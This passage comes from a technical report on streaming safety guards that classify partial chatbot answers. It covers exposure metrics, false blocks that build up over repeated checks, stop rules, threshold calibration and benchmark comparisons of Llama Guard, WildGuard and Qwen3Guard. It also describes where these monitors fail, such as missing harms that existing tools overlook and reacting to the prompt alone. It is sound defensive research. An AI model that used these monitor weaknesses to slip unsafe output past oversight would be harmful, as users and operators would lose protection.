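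Part of the difference may come from measuring in sentences rather than words. If the first harmful word is the fifteenth in a 20-word opening sentence, as it easily could be, the answer is unsafe from its first sentence but harmless for its first ten words. The texts also differ. Li, Wu and colleagues collected answers of up to 2,048 tokens from recent models, which may put more introductions and disclaimers before the harmful part. Their labels are also uncertain. Kimi-K2 agreed with human judgments on 97% of complete answers in a check, but finding the exact word where harm begins is harder than labelling the whole answer.

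Even careful labellers could disagree about where an answer becomes unsafe. In the FineHarm answer about hacking into someone's email, one person might put the onset at the heading that repeats the request, another at the "However" after the disclaimer, and a third at the first usable instruction. Granite Guardian reports that people disagree about whether complete answers are unsafe, and locating the onset requires a second judgment.

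The onset also depends on how a study treats labels between safe and unsafe, such as "uncertain" in StreamSafe, the data set of Yu and colleagues. If an answer becomes uncertain at its third sentence and unsafe at its fifth, the onset could be set at either sentence.

These choices can change the result considerably. In the worked example, suppose another labeller puts the onset four sentences later, at token 141. The guard still flags the text at the same points, but the answer now has 2,600 unsafe tokens, and users see 750 of them if text is shown immediately. The exposure reduction rises from 62% to 71%. A difference of a few percentage points between two guards is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless both studies used the same labels.

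### Why a token count can mislead

Counting tokens treats every token after the onset as equally harmful. Suppose an answer reveals a private person's home address in its eleventh sentence and then continues with 290 tokens of general remarks. A guard that stops the answer at token 150 prevents 83% of the exposure by this count, but the user already has the address. A hold-back buffer would reduce the harm here much more than the token count indicates, because the user would never see the chunk with the address. But if a long set of instructions is useless without its last step, stopping just before that step may prevent most of the harm even though the user has seen nearly all the unsafe tokens.

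The formula also counts as unsafe any harmless text that follows an onset, such as the omelette recipe in the answer about hacking. A researcher could count only the sentences labelled harmful, but stopping an answer removes everything that follows, and this count would not reflect whether the guard removed the harmless part.

A flag that comes too early is harder to detect in the figures. Compare the guard from the worked example, guard A, with a guard B that flags all ten answers at token 50, well before the onset at token 101. Text is shown at once, sentences have ten tokens each, and missed answers count as flags at the last sentence:

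| Measure | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure reduction | 62% | 100% |
| Detection within six sentences | 0% | 100% |
| Mean first detection sentence | 21.5 | 5 |
| On time / late / missed | 0 / 8 / 2 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Mean withheld tokens | 185 | 350 |
| Detected answers flagged within the first fifth | 0% | 100% |

Guard B does better on every measure, although it stopped the answers while their text was still harmless. It may have predicted the unsafe text from how the answers began, or it may have stopped them because of the user's question. It may even stop every answer at token 50, whatever the content. The table would be the same in all three cases because it contains only unsafe answers. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to run the guard on safe answers and count how many it stops. Yu and colleagues report a streaming false positive rate next to their timing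 figures for this reason.

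## Why repeated checks block safe answers

Every extra check gives a guard another chance to block a safe answer by mistake, so repeated checks can block more safe answers even when the guard is equally accurate on each check. The size of the increase depends mainly on whether the mistakes fall on the same answers or on different ones.

### The streaming false positive rate

Yu and colleagues report a streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe answers that the guard flags at one or more of their prefixes:

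streaming false positive rate = safe answers flagged at any prefix / all safe answers

To calculate it, they run the guard after every sentence of every safe answer. An answer with one wrong verdict out of thirty counts the same as one with thirty, because a live system would have cut off both.

When any single flag stops the answer, repeated checks block at least as many safe answers as one check of the complete answer. Any safe answer that the guard would flag when complete is still blocked, either at the end or earlier. Earlier checks can only add to these, since a "safe" verdict at the end comes too late to undo a stop. Suppose a guard flags 20 of 1,000 safe answers when they are complete, and another 35 only at some earlier prefix. Its false positive rate is 2% on complete answers and 5.5% in streaming.

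The comparison assumes that both cases use the same guard, threshold and answers. It can fail if the stop rule requires several flags. It can also fail if the last check covers only the latest chunk and some context, as in NeMo Guardrails, because the guard then never classifies the complete answer.

### How errors accumulate

Take 1,000 safe answers with 20 checks each, and a guard that wrongly flags 1% of them at each check. That makes ten wrong flags per check and 200 in total. If the errors are fully correlated, the same ten answers receive all 200 flags and the guard blocks 1% of safe answers. If every flag falls on a different answer, it blocks 200 answers, or 20%, which is the upper bound. If the errors are independent, some answers receive more than one flag, and the share blocked is

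1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%

The number of checks depends on the step. For a safe answer of 400 tokens and the same 1% error per check:

| Step | Checks | Fully correlated errors | Independent errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chunk of 50 tokens | 8 | 1% | 7.7% | 8% |
| Sentence of 10 tokens | 40 | 1% | 33.1% | 40% |
| One token | 400 | 1% | 98.2% | 100% |

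Real errors fall between full correlation and independence because successive prefixes overlap. After 200 tokens, a new ten-token sentence makes up less than 5% of the text the guard receives. If a phrase near the start caused a wrong flag, the next check still includes that phrase, the same user prompt and the same policy. A guard that misapplies the policy will also tend to repeat the mistake. The overlap is smaller near the beginning, where a ten-token sentence can double the length of the prefix, so verdicts are likely to change more between checks.

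Li and colleagues measured the accumulation directly, although this was not their main purpose. They trained four classifiers on complete answers from FineHarm, then tested each of them once on the complete answer and again at every token. The false-block rates below follow from the shares of harmless answers that the classifiers passed:

| Classifier | Parameters | False blocks, one check | False blocks, check at every token |
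|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.4B | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 6.7% | 36.8% |

With repeated checks, the 1.5B model caught 98.7% of harmful answers, only slightly more than the 98.3% it caught with one check. The rates of blocked safe answers also rose despite some protection against stray flags. For the repeated checks, Li and colleagues used a stop rule that required between one and ten flagged tokens, choosing the number that worked best on a separate set of answers.

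These results show that the errors were correlated, but far from fully. The harmless answers in FineHarm average about 216 words, so an answer of average length received more than 200 checks. If the 7B model had made independent errors at its full-answer rate of 6.7%, it would have blocked about nine in ten answers of that length, even if blocking required ten flags. It blocked fewer than four in ten. This calculation assumes that the model errs as often on prefixes as on complete answers. It probably errs more often on prefixes, which would make the correlation stronger.

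### Ambiguous prefixes

Some false blocks happen because the text so far really is unclear. Suppose a scout leader asks what to teach children about camp stoves. The scores here are invented:

| Sentence | Score after it |
|---|---|
| "A camp stove burning in a closed tent can kill everyone inside." | 0.35 |
| "The gas has no smell, and people who are asleep do not wake up." | 0.62 |
| "So always cook outside, even in heavy rain." | 0.30 |
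| "Put a battery-powered alarm in the tent as well." | 0.12 |

The complete answer is clearly a safety lesson, but its first two sentences only describe a danger and explain why people fail to notice it. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 stops the answer there, before any advice. The leader is left with a frightening fact and no instructions for avoiding the danger, which is arguably worse than getting the full answer or no answer.

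A better guard can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Suppose 100 answers to the same question share an opening, and 60 of them become harmful. At that point the texts are identical, so any guard has to give them all the same score until more text distinguishes them. Stopping them all at the opening blocks 40 safe answers, while waiting lets 60 harmful ones continue.

Kavumba and colleagues tested different ways of handling this uncertainty in training. For each prefix, they generated 16 continuations, had another guard score the results, and combined the scores into a target for their own guard to learn. Their main version used the average score as the target, another used the score of the most harmful continuation, and a third used the score of the least harmful one.

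| Training target | Unsafe answers flagged on time | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Compared with training on the average, training on the worst case raised on-time flags by 2.5 percentage points and false blocks by 2.3 points. Training on the best case lowered on-time flags by ten points and false blocks by only 0.4 points, which looks like a poor tradeoff. The two rates were measured on different test sets. The safe answers share much of their wording with unsafe requests, so they are harder to classify than ordinary safe answers.

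### A stepwise test on physics solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared checking complete texts with checking them at every step, though not for unsafe content. They gave eight general-purpose language models 237 written solutions to hard physics problems and asked them to find the first false step. In the stepwise condition, a model received the problem and the solution up to the current step, and decided whether that step introduced an error. An error reported at any step flagged the whole solution.

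Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no error. The share of these that a model left unflagged (its specificity) ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Anthropic's Fable 5, so DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 82% of them and Fable 5 about 3%. If each solution had ten steps and wrong flags were independent across steps, these rates would correspond to wrongly flagging about 16% of steps for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.3% for Fable 5. Yeadon and colleagues report that the weaker models produced most of the accumulated false positives. They conclude that a monitor like DeepSeek V4 Flash could not act as a selective gate on a live process without substantial recalibration or a better way of combining its verdicts.

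However, the range does not show that stepwise checking caused the false alarms. The same two models had specificities of 0.078 and 0.961 when they judged complete solutions, so both had slightly higher specificity step by step. Across all eight models, the reported averages imply a specificity of about 0.65 in either condition. Detection was worse step by step, with the models missing 42% of the faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they saw the whole text. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the stepwise condition changed several things at once, since it also hid later steps and split up the text.

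The result applies only partly to guards. In this experiment, a false claim counted as an error even if a later step corrected it, whereas the camp stove answer becomes clearly acceptable once the advice arrives. The models also judged only the newest step and were told to assume that the earlier ones had already been checked. A guard normally classifies the whole prefix again, so it probably repeats the same errors more often. The experiment supports the general point that acting on any single flag produces many false alarms when a monitor has a high error rate per check, but its specificities can't be used to estimate how many safe chatbot answers a guard would block.

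### Stop rules

An operator can make the system less sensitive to a single wrong verdict by changing the stop rule. This usually delays the stop on unsafe answers too. To compare the rules, take the camp stove answer and an unsafe answer whose third sentence is the first unsafe one. The unsafe answer scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.58, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 after its first six sentences. Each sentence has ten tokens, and the user sees text at once:

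| Stop rule | Camp stove answer | Unsafe answer stops after | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 0.5 or more | blocked | sentence 3 | – |
| One score of 0.8 or more | passes | sentence 5 | 20 tokens |
| Two consecutive scores of 0.5 or more | passes | sentence 4 | 10 tokens |
| Three scores of 0.5 or more in total | passes | sentence 5 | 20 tokens |
| No verdict before sentence 4, then one score of 0.5 or more | passes | sentence 4 | 10 tokens |

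With a higher threshold, the added exposure depends on how quickly the score rises. An unsafe answer whose score peaks at 0.75 would stay below the higher threshold, and the user would see all of it. The "uncertain" label of Yu and colleagues offers a similar choice. They count it as a flag in their main streaming tests. Counting only "unsafe" could lower the false positive rate but not raise it, and would stop some harmful answers later or not at all.

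The streaming variant of Qwen3Guard blocks an answer only after two consecutive flags. If the guard keeps flagging the unsafe text, this rule delays the block by exactly one check. That exposes one more token with a token-level guard, about ten more with a sentence-level guard and 200 more with a guard that checks 200-token chunks. If each of 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer, the rule would reduce false blocks from 18.2% to 0.19%. Correlation between errors removes much of that benefit. If a wrong flag is followed by another at the next check half the time, the rule prevents only about half of the false blocks.

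At the token level, two flags in a row are only one token apart. The rule filters out a flag that lasts a single token, but the camp stove answer might look unsafe for a dozen tokens before the word "outside" appears. A token-level guard could easily flag two of those in a row and block the answer.

**A count of flagged tokens.** The monitor from Li and colleagues stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, whether or not they are consecutive. They varied k from one to ten and reported precision and recall. The false-block rates here are calculated from those figures and the proportion of harmful answers in FineHarm:

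| Flagged tokens required | Precision | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 84% | about 1% | about 15% |
| 10 | about 98% | about 9% | about 1.5% |

Raising k to ten prevents about nine in ten false blocks but leaves about nine times as many harmful answers undetected. The operator has to decide which error matters more. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for filtering children's content and a larger one for customer service. A larger k also delays blocking. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers carry a harmful label, so if the monitor flags words at that rate, nine more flagged words would take roughly 27 more words of text.

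One weakness of this rule is that its count of flags never resets. If a monitor wrongly flags one token in 500, a safe answer of 5,000 tokens gets ten flags on average and is likely to be cut off near the end. Counting only the flags in, say, the last 100 tokens would avoid this.

The software can ignore all verdicts until the answer reaches a minimum length. This prevents false blocks caused by very short openings and removes some of the checks most likely to be unstable. It does not prevent false blocks caused by ambiguous passages later in the answer. If an answer is unsafe from the start, a 50-token minimum means the user may see up to 50 unsafe tokens before a stop is possible. Such answers make up most of the test set that Kavumba and colleagues used. Li and colleagues found that their monitor stopped about half of harmful answers within the first tenth of the text, or roughly the first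 42 words of an average answer, so a 50-token minimum would delay many of those stops.

After a guard flags a partial answer, the software can run a second check before stopping the answer. This check can use the same guard with a more detailed instruction, a different guard, or a larger one that would be too slow to run at every step. If the second check takes half a second and the display keeps running at 40 tokens a second, the user sees 20 more tokens, which pausing the display would prevent.

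If the first guard flags 7.4% of safe answers and the second clears four-fifths of those, false blocks fall to about 1.5%. If the second guard also wrongly clears 5% of the unsafe answers that the first one caught, the detection rate falls from 90.5% to 86%. These figures assume that the second guard checks each flagged answer only once. In practice, the first guard may flag a cleared answer again at the next step, and each new check by the second guard could wrongly block a safe answer. The second guard also helps less if it was trained on similar data and makes the same mistakes.

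An operator with a hold-back buffer can use most of these rules without adding exposure, by holding new text from the first flag until later verdicts confirm or clear it. If the rule ignores verdicts below a minimum length, the software holds all text until the first verdict that counts. Holding text pauses the display. For a ten-token sentence at 40 tokens a second, the pause lasts a quarter of a second plus the time for the check. The buffer does not reduce exposure to unsafe text that never scores high enough to trigger a hold.

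### Setting the threshold on whole answers

A threshold that lets the guard flag 1% of separate prefixes of safe answers can block more than 1% of the answers themselves. With 20 checks per answer and a 1% error rate at each check, the guard could block anywhere from 1% to 20% of safe answers, depending on how much the errors overlap. Dividing the 1% target by the number of checks gives an error rate of 0.05% per check, which guarantees that the guard blocks no more than 1% of safe answers. But because real errors overlap, this threshold would usually be stricter than necessary, and the guard would miss unsafe answers that it could catch while still meeting the target.

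A better method uses whole answers:

1. Collect complete safe answers that resemble the product's real traffic, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Run the guard on each answer at exactly the steps planned for live use.
3. Record the highest score that each answer reaches at any step.
4. Sort these peak scores and choose the threshold that the desired share of answers reaches. For a target of 1%, this lies between the tenth and eleventh highest peaks.
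5. Measure the false positive rate again on different safe answers.

This calculation uses the camp stove answer's peak score of 0.62, not its final score of 0.12. The method accounts for correlation without estimating it, because it counts each answer once, however many flags the answer receives.

Other stop rules change only the number used in the third step. If a rule requires two consecutive flags, the number is the highest level that two neighbouring scores both reach. For the camp stove scores of 0.35, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.12, that is 0.35, from the first two scores. If a rule requires three flags in total, the number is the third-highest score, here 0.30. If a rule sets a minimum length, the operator ignores the scores from before that length.

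A thousand answers give only a rough estimate of a low false-block rate. If ten are flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The threshold also applies only to the step size and the kind of answers used to set it. Moving from 50-token chunks to single tokens adds checks, and so do longer answers. An overall rate of 1% may combine almost no false blocks in short replies with many in long ones, so calculating the rate separately by length is useful.

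### Why most stopped answers can be safe

Because unsafe answers are rare, even a single check can stop more safe answers than unsafe ones, and repeated checks add to the wrong stops. Yu and colleagues report that their guard flags 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and 7.41% of safe answers at some point, averaged over five test sets. Suppose a product generates 10,000 answers and 1% of them are unsafe:

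| | Answers | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | about 90 |
| Safe | 9,900 | about 734 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 824 |

About 89% of the stopped answers are safe. The figure of 90.5% leaves out unsafe answers that the guard catches after the second sentence, but even if it caught all 100 unsafe answers, 88% of the stopped answers would still be safe. For even half of the stops to be correct, the operator would need a streaming false positive rate of about 0.9%.

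The result changes greatly with the share of unsafe answers:

| Unsafe answers in traffic | Share of stopped answers that are safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 43% | 10% |

The last row uses the proportions in Yu and colleagues' test set, which has 683 safe answers and 517 that are unsafe or uncertain. At the same two error rates, nine in ten stops are correct with these proportions, compared with only about one in nine in the 1% example.

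The error rates may also differ in ordinary use. Safety test sets contain many safe answers about dangerous subjects, including refusals and harmless replies with alarming words. A guard probably makes fewer mistakes on recipes, spreadsheets and holiday plans, so 7.41% may be too high for a general-purpose chatbot. It could be too low for a product that writes long reports or code, which would need many more checks per answer than the short answers in the delay test by Yu and colleagues. It could also be too low for a medical or security product, which would have more safe answers that resemble unsafe ones.

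The results depend heavily on the test set. The same guard flagged 4.5% of safe answers on one of the five test sets and 15.2% on another. An operator can get a more relevant figure by running the guard on real traffic without letting it block anything, then having people review a random sample of the flagged answers. This lets the operator estimate, before any user loses an answer, how many of the guard's blocks would be wrong.

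## What off-the-shelf guards achieve on partial answers

On standard test sets, open guards trained only on complete texts catch nearly three-quarters of unsafe answers within about the first 20 tokens, but they also stop almost one in five safe answers. The main evidence comes from three studies, which differ in their test answers, how often the guard ran and how success was defined.

### Five open guards, checked after every sentence

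Yu and colleagues ran five open guards on five test sets to compare them with their own guard. After each sentence of an answer, the open guard received the prompt and the answer so far, and one flag was enough to count as a stop. Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen (the ordinary Qwen3Guard) are made for complete texts, while Qwen3Guard-Stream is the variant that the Qwen team trained for unfinished ones.

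The software also splits at commas, so its "sentences" are short, and two of them come to about 20 tokens. An answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps" has "Sure," as its first sentence.

BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF are collections of questions and answers with safety labels. XSTest focuses on harmless questions that look dangerous. The WildGuard team made WildGuardTest. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, in which the generator writes out its reasoning before the answer.

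| Test set | Guard | Training texts | Unsafe answers flagged within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3, 8B | complete | 51% | 59% | 79% | 9.9% |
| | Llama Guard 4, 12B | complete | 47% | 56% | 79% | 6.4% |
| | WildGuard, 7B | complete | 78% | 83% | 93% | 23.8% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | complete | 72% | 80% | 92% | 14.0% |
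| | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | prefixes | 65% | 77% | 89% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | Llama Guard 3 | complete | 81% | 85% | 92% | 15.2% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | complete | 71% | 78% | 89% | 12.3% |
| | WildGuard | complete | 93% | 95% | 98% | 26.0% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete | 90% | 95% | 99% | 20.2% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | prefixes | 77% | 92% | 98% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 3 | complete | 86% | 87% | 91% | 15.2% |
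| | Llama Guard 4 | complete | 79% | 83% | 91% | 4.4% |
| | WildGuard | complete | 87% | 90% | 94% | 5.7% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete | 87% | 91% | 97% | 5.2% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | prefixes | 74% | 90% | 95% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | Llama Guard 3 | complete | 60% | 63% | 70% | 14.8% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | complete | 37% | 42% | 60% | 7.7% |
| | WildGuard | complete | 65% | 71% | 79% | 11.0% |
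| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete | 64% | 71% | 80% | 7.9% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | prefixes | 34% | 53% | 67% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | Llama Guard 3 | complete | 42% | 75% | 88% | 59.4% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | complete | 25% | 31% | 78% | 27.1% |
| | WildGuard | complete | 48% | 62% | 93% | 45.2% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete | 35% | 52% | 95% | 45.4% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | prefixes | 26% | 37% | 91% | 12.6% |
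| Average (calculated) | Llama Guard 3 | complete | 64% | 74% | 84% | 22.9% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | complete | 52% | 58% | 79% | 11.5% |
| | WildGuard | complete | 74% | 80% | 91% | 22.3% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete | 70% | 78% | 93% | 18.5% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | prefixes | 55% | 70% | 88% | 9.3% |

WildGuard catches the most unsafe answers in the first sentence, partly because it flags more answers overall. On the four test sets other than StreamSafe, it flags 17% of safe answers, compared with 12% for Qwen3Guard-Gen. It also catches about three percentage points more of the unsafe answers in the first sentence. By the second sentence, the two guards catch nearly the same share.

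On XSTest and WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 3 flags two to three times as many safe answers as Qwen3Guard-Gen but catches fewer unsafe ones. Its best early result is on StreamSafe, where it catches 75% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flags 59% of the safe answers there at some point. A guard that flags most safe answers will catch many unsafe ones early even if it can barely tell the two apart.

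Llama Guard 4 flags fewer unsafe answers and fewer safe ones. Within two sentences, Qwen3Guard-Stream catches more unsafe answers than Llama Guard 4 on all five sets, with fewer false blocks on three of them. Its average rate of false blocks is half that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, a model of the same size from the same makers, but its detection rate is eight points lower within two sentences and about four points lower within six.

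Part of the difference between guards comes from their thresholds, since Yu and colleagues used each guard's standard verdict. A fair ranking would require setting every guard to the same streaming false positive rate before comparing how early each one reacts.

Yu and colleagues also tested two commercial general-purpose models, instructing them only to judge the answer as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.5 caught an average of 66% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 18% of safe ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 54% and flagged 9%. Both flagged unsafe answers later than the specialised 7B and 8B guards did.

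Unsafe answers average about 87 tokens in BeaverTails and 470 in WildGuardTest, judging by the number of tokens that early stopping saved. Six ten-token sentences therefore cover roughly two-thirds of a typical BeaverTails answer but only an eighth of a WildGuardTest one, so the table's lower detection rates on WildGuardTest are probably the better guide for a chatbot that writes long answers.

An early flag is also not always correct. Most of these test sets do not mark where the unsafe text begins, so some flags may come before it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual guard, reports that its base model first flagged unsafe answers a median of 40 tokens before the unsafe text began.

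### Two complete-text guards, checked every eight tokens

*AERIC* reports much lower figures for WildGuard. The researchers gave two generators 904 harmful requests, 320 from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench. They told the generators to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers, and limited each answer to 128 tokens. They then replayed the recorded answers and ran ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard on the text so far after every eight tokens. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream checked every token. A single unsafe verdict counted as a stop.

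Each cell gives the share of answers stopped within 8 tokens and then within 64:

| Guard | HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | SocialHarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 3% → 22% | 3% → 21% | 1% → 20% | 1% → 12% |
| WildGuard | 13% → 14% | 22% → 38% | 11% → 12% | 27% → 33% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 5% → 11% | 4% → 33% | 3% → 7% | 6% → 30% |

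WildGuard and ShieldGemma were both trained on complete texts, but WildGuard tends to stop answers much earlier. Of the Qwen3-8B answers that WildGuard stopped within 64 tokens, it stopped more than nine in ten within the first eight. For ShieldGemma, the proportion was at most one in seven in every column. An operator using ShieldGemma would therefore show more of each answer before stopping it, and later checks of the same answers would add little with WildGuard.

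These percentages are shares of all the answers, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only unsafe ones. A low figure could therefore mean that the guard missed harmful text or that the generator wrote little of it. The generator clearly affects the figure, since WildGuard stopped 38% of Gemma's answers and only 14% of Qwen's on the same HarmBench requests. The study also doesn't report how often these guards wrongly stop safe answers early.

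ShieldGemma's low figures may also be due to its policies, not just to the use of prefixes. The researchers gave it four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. On complete answers containing good or harmful personal advice, ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.37, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful answer usually received a lower score than a harmless one. WildGuard's AUC on the same answers was 0.68. Waiting for the complete answer will not help a guard detect a type of harm that its policy does not cover.

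### The gap between complete and partial answers

Yu and colleagues also tested the guards on complete answers, which allows a direct comparison for StreamSafe. The test has 683 safe answers and 517 unsafe or uncertain ones. For a given F1, a guard has the most false positives if it catches every unsafe answer, so F1 sets an upper limit on the false-block rate. At an F1 of 0.953, the guard can have flagged at most 51 safe answers, or 7.5%.

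| Guard | F1 on complete answers | Safe answers flagged when complete (calculated maximum) | Safe answers flagged at some prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.954 | 7.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.953 | 7.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.918 | 13.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.910 | 15.0% | 27.1% |

The two guards with the best scores on complete answers block at least six times as many safe answers when they check every prefix as when they check only the complete answer. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest F1 and blocks the fewest safe answers. An operator who chose among these four guards by their published accuracy on complete answers could easily pick one that blocks nearly half of safe answers when it checks every prefix.

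StreamSafe may be especially hard because its answers include reasoning. Before declining a harmful request, an answer may contain several sentences that restate the request and discuss what the user wants, so many of its prefixes discuss a crime before any refusal appears. Still, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged only 12.6% of these safe answers and GPT-5.5 flagged 7.4%, so it is possible to judge such prefixes correctly.

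A guard's accuracy on complete answers is also a poor guide to how early it flags unsafe ones. On WildGuardTest, GPT-5.5 and WildGuard have nearly the same F1, 0.744 and 0.753, but WildGuard flagged 71% of the unsafe answers within two sentences, while GPT-5.5 flagged 39%. GPT-5.5 may have been slow to recognise harm, or it may have correctly waited until harmful text appeared.

The four classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on complete FineHarm answers provide a more controlled test of the gap, although they are not released guards. The training and test answers came from the same source and followed the same labelling rules, so an unfamiliar policy cannot explain why the classifiers blocked more safe answers when they checked every token. The other two measures changed as follows:

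| Classifier | Harmful answers caught: complete → partial | Flags that were correct: complete → partial |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.0% → 96.5% | 96.1% → 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 94.5% → 90.6% | 95.9% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.3% → 98.7% | 97.7% → 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.3% → 98.4% | 91.6% → 67.9% |

Only the 0.5B model caught noticeably fewer harmful answers when it checked partial text. For the other models, nearly all of the drop in performance came from stopping safe answers. Almost a third of the answers the 7B model stopped were safe, even though 44% of the answers in FineHarm are harmful. In ordinary traffic, where harmful answers are much rarer, safe answers would make up a far higher proportion of those stopped.

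The size of this gap depends partly on the stop rule. Li and colleagues chose the best number of flagged tokens and the best score threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. The highest threshold was best for all four classifiers, and the maximum of ten tokens was best for three. Because these settings are at the edge of the search range, settings beyond it might have blocked fewer safe answers, though perhaps they would also have missed more harmful ones.

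Neither study reports a guard's error rate at each prefix, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from guards judging fragments less accurately and how much comes from repeated checks giving them more chances to make a mistake. An operator could reduce the second problem by checking less often, but that would not necessarily reduce the first.

### How closely the test answers resemble real ones

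All these figures depend on where the unsafe answers came from. A well-trained generator refuses most harmful requests, so researchers often have to get harmful text another way. For part of FineHarm, Li and colleagues used a generator with its safety training removed. In the *AERIC* tests, the generators were told not to refuse. For StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues used simulated harmful requests to obtain both safe and unsafe answers. A current chatbot would probably decline many of the requests that produced these answers.

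The labels can also favour answers that are easy to detect. Li and colleagues labelled the answers they generated themselves by majority vote of three existing moderation tools, including Llama Guard, so an answer counted as harmful only if at least two tools flagged it. Harmful answers that existing tools tend to miss are therefore less likely to be labelled harmful in the test, although they are the ones most likely to get past a guard in use.

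Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a related problem in guards that check requests. He collected 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, prepared several versions of each with the same intent, and sampled eight answers to each version from Google's generator Gemma-4-31B-IT. A request counted as answered if the generator complied at least once. Each guard's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, which avoids the threshold problem in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

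In the version that the generator answered most often, it answered 340 of the requests and refused 307:

| Guard | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 63% | 55% |

All four guards did better on requests the generator refused than on those it answered, and this held in the other versions. With a second generator, Qwen3-32B, the guards flagged refused requests between 1.0 and 3.4 times as often as answered ones in the corresponding version. Loosening the thresholds until the guards flagged up to 10% of ordinary requests narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

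Karne checked in two ways whether the difference between refused and answered requests arises because the generator answers the milder ones, which a guard could reasonably pass. First, he compared refused and answered requests within each of eight categories of harm, and the combined results for the four guards showed the same difference in all of them. Second, he had two automated graders assess the answers to 344 requests that the generator refused in one version and answered in another. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 86% of these requests.

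The difference matters for exposure because a refused request produces no unsafe text for a guard to withhold. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 900 and answers 100. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 would flag 234 of the refused requests and four of the answered ones. Its overall recall would be 24%, but it would prevent exposure for only 4% of the answered requests. WildGuard would have an overall recall of 61% and prevent exposure for 47% of the answered requests.

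The guards in this experiment read only the requests, so the rates do not transfer directly to prefix checks. A guard that checks an answer can also flag the unsafe text itself, even if it would have passed the request. But after only one or two sentences of about ten tokens each, the verdict may still depend heavily on the request. The early detection rates on standard test sets are therefore probably higher than they would be on the unsafe answers that a well-trained generator writes. Rates measured after more of the answer should be less inflated.

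An operator can test this on the product's own generator by sending it a varied set of harmful requests, keeping the answers that reviewers judge unsafe, and measuring exposure only on those. Karne estimates that measuring a guard on the requests a generator answers takes a few thousand samples and a model to judge them.

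## When the guard reacts to the question instead of the answer

A guard that checks an answer normally receives the user's question too, and in most test sets the question largely predicts the correct label. Kavumba and colleagues note that in the public data sets they trained on, unsafe answers come only from unsafe prompts. A guard can therefore score well by classifying only the question. Such a guard would flag harmful answers at their first words and so appear to reduce exposure very well, but it would also block refusals, safety advice and other harmless answers to the same questions.

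FineHarm shows how far this shortcut can go. All but 160 of its 12,837 harmful answers follow harmful prompts, and so do 6,091 of its 16,245 harmless answers. Imagine a guard that classifies every prompt perfectly and never processes a word of the answer:

| Result on FineHarm (calculated) | |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped at the first token | 98.8% |
| Harmless answers stopped | 37.5% |
| Flags that are correct | 67.5% |
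| F1 | 0.80 |

For comparison, *HaloGuard 2.0* lists average F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.84 for the Qwen3Guard models on six other test sets of answers. A respectable F1 is therefore weak evidence that a guard uses the answer at all.

### How well the question predicts the answer

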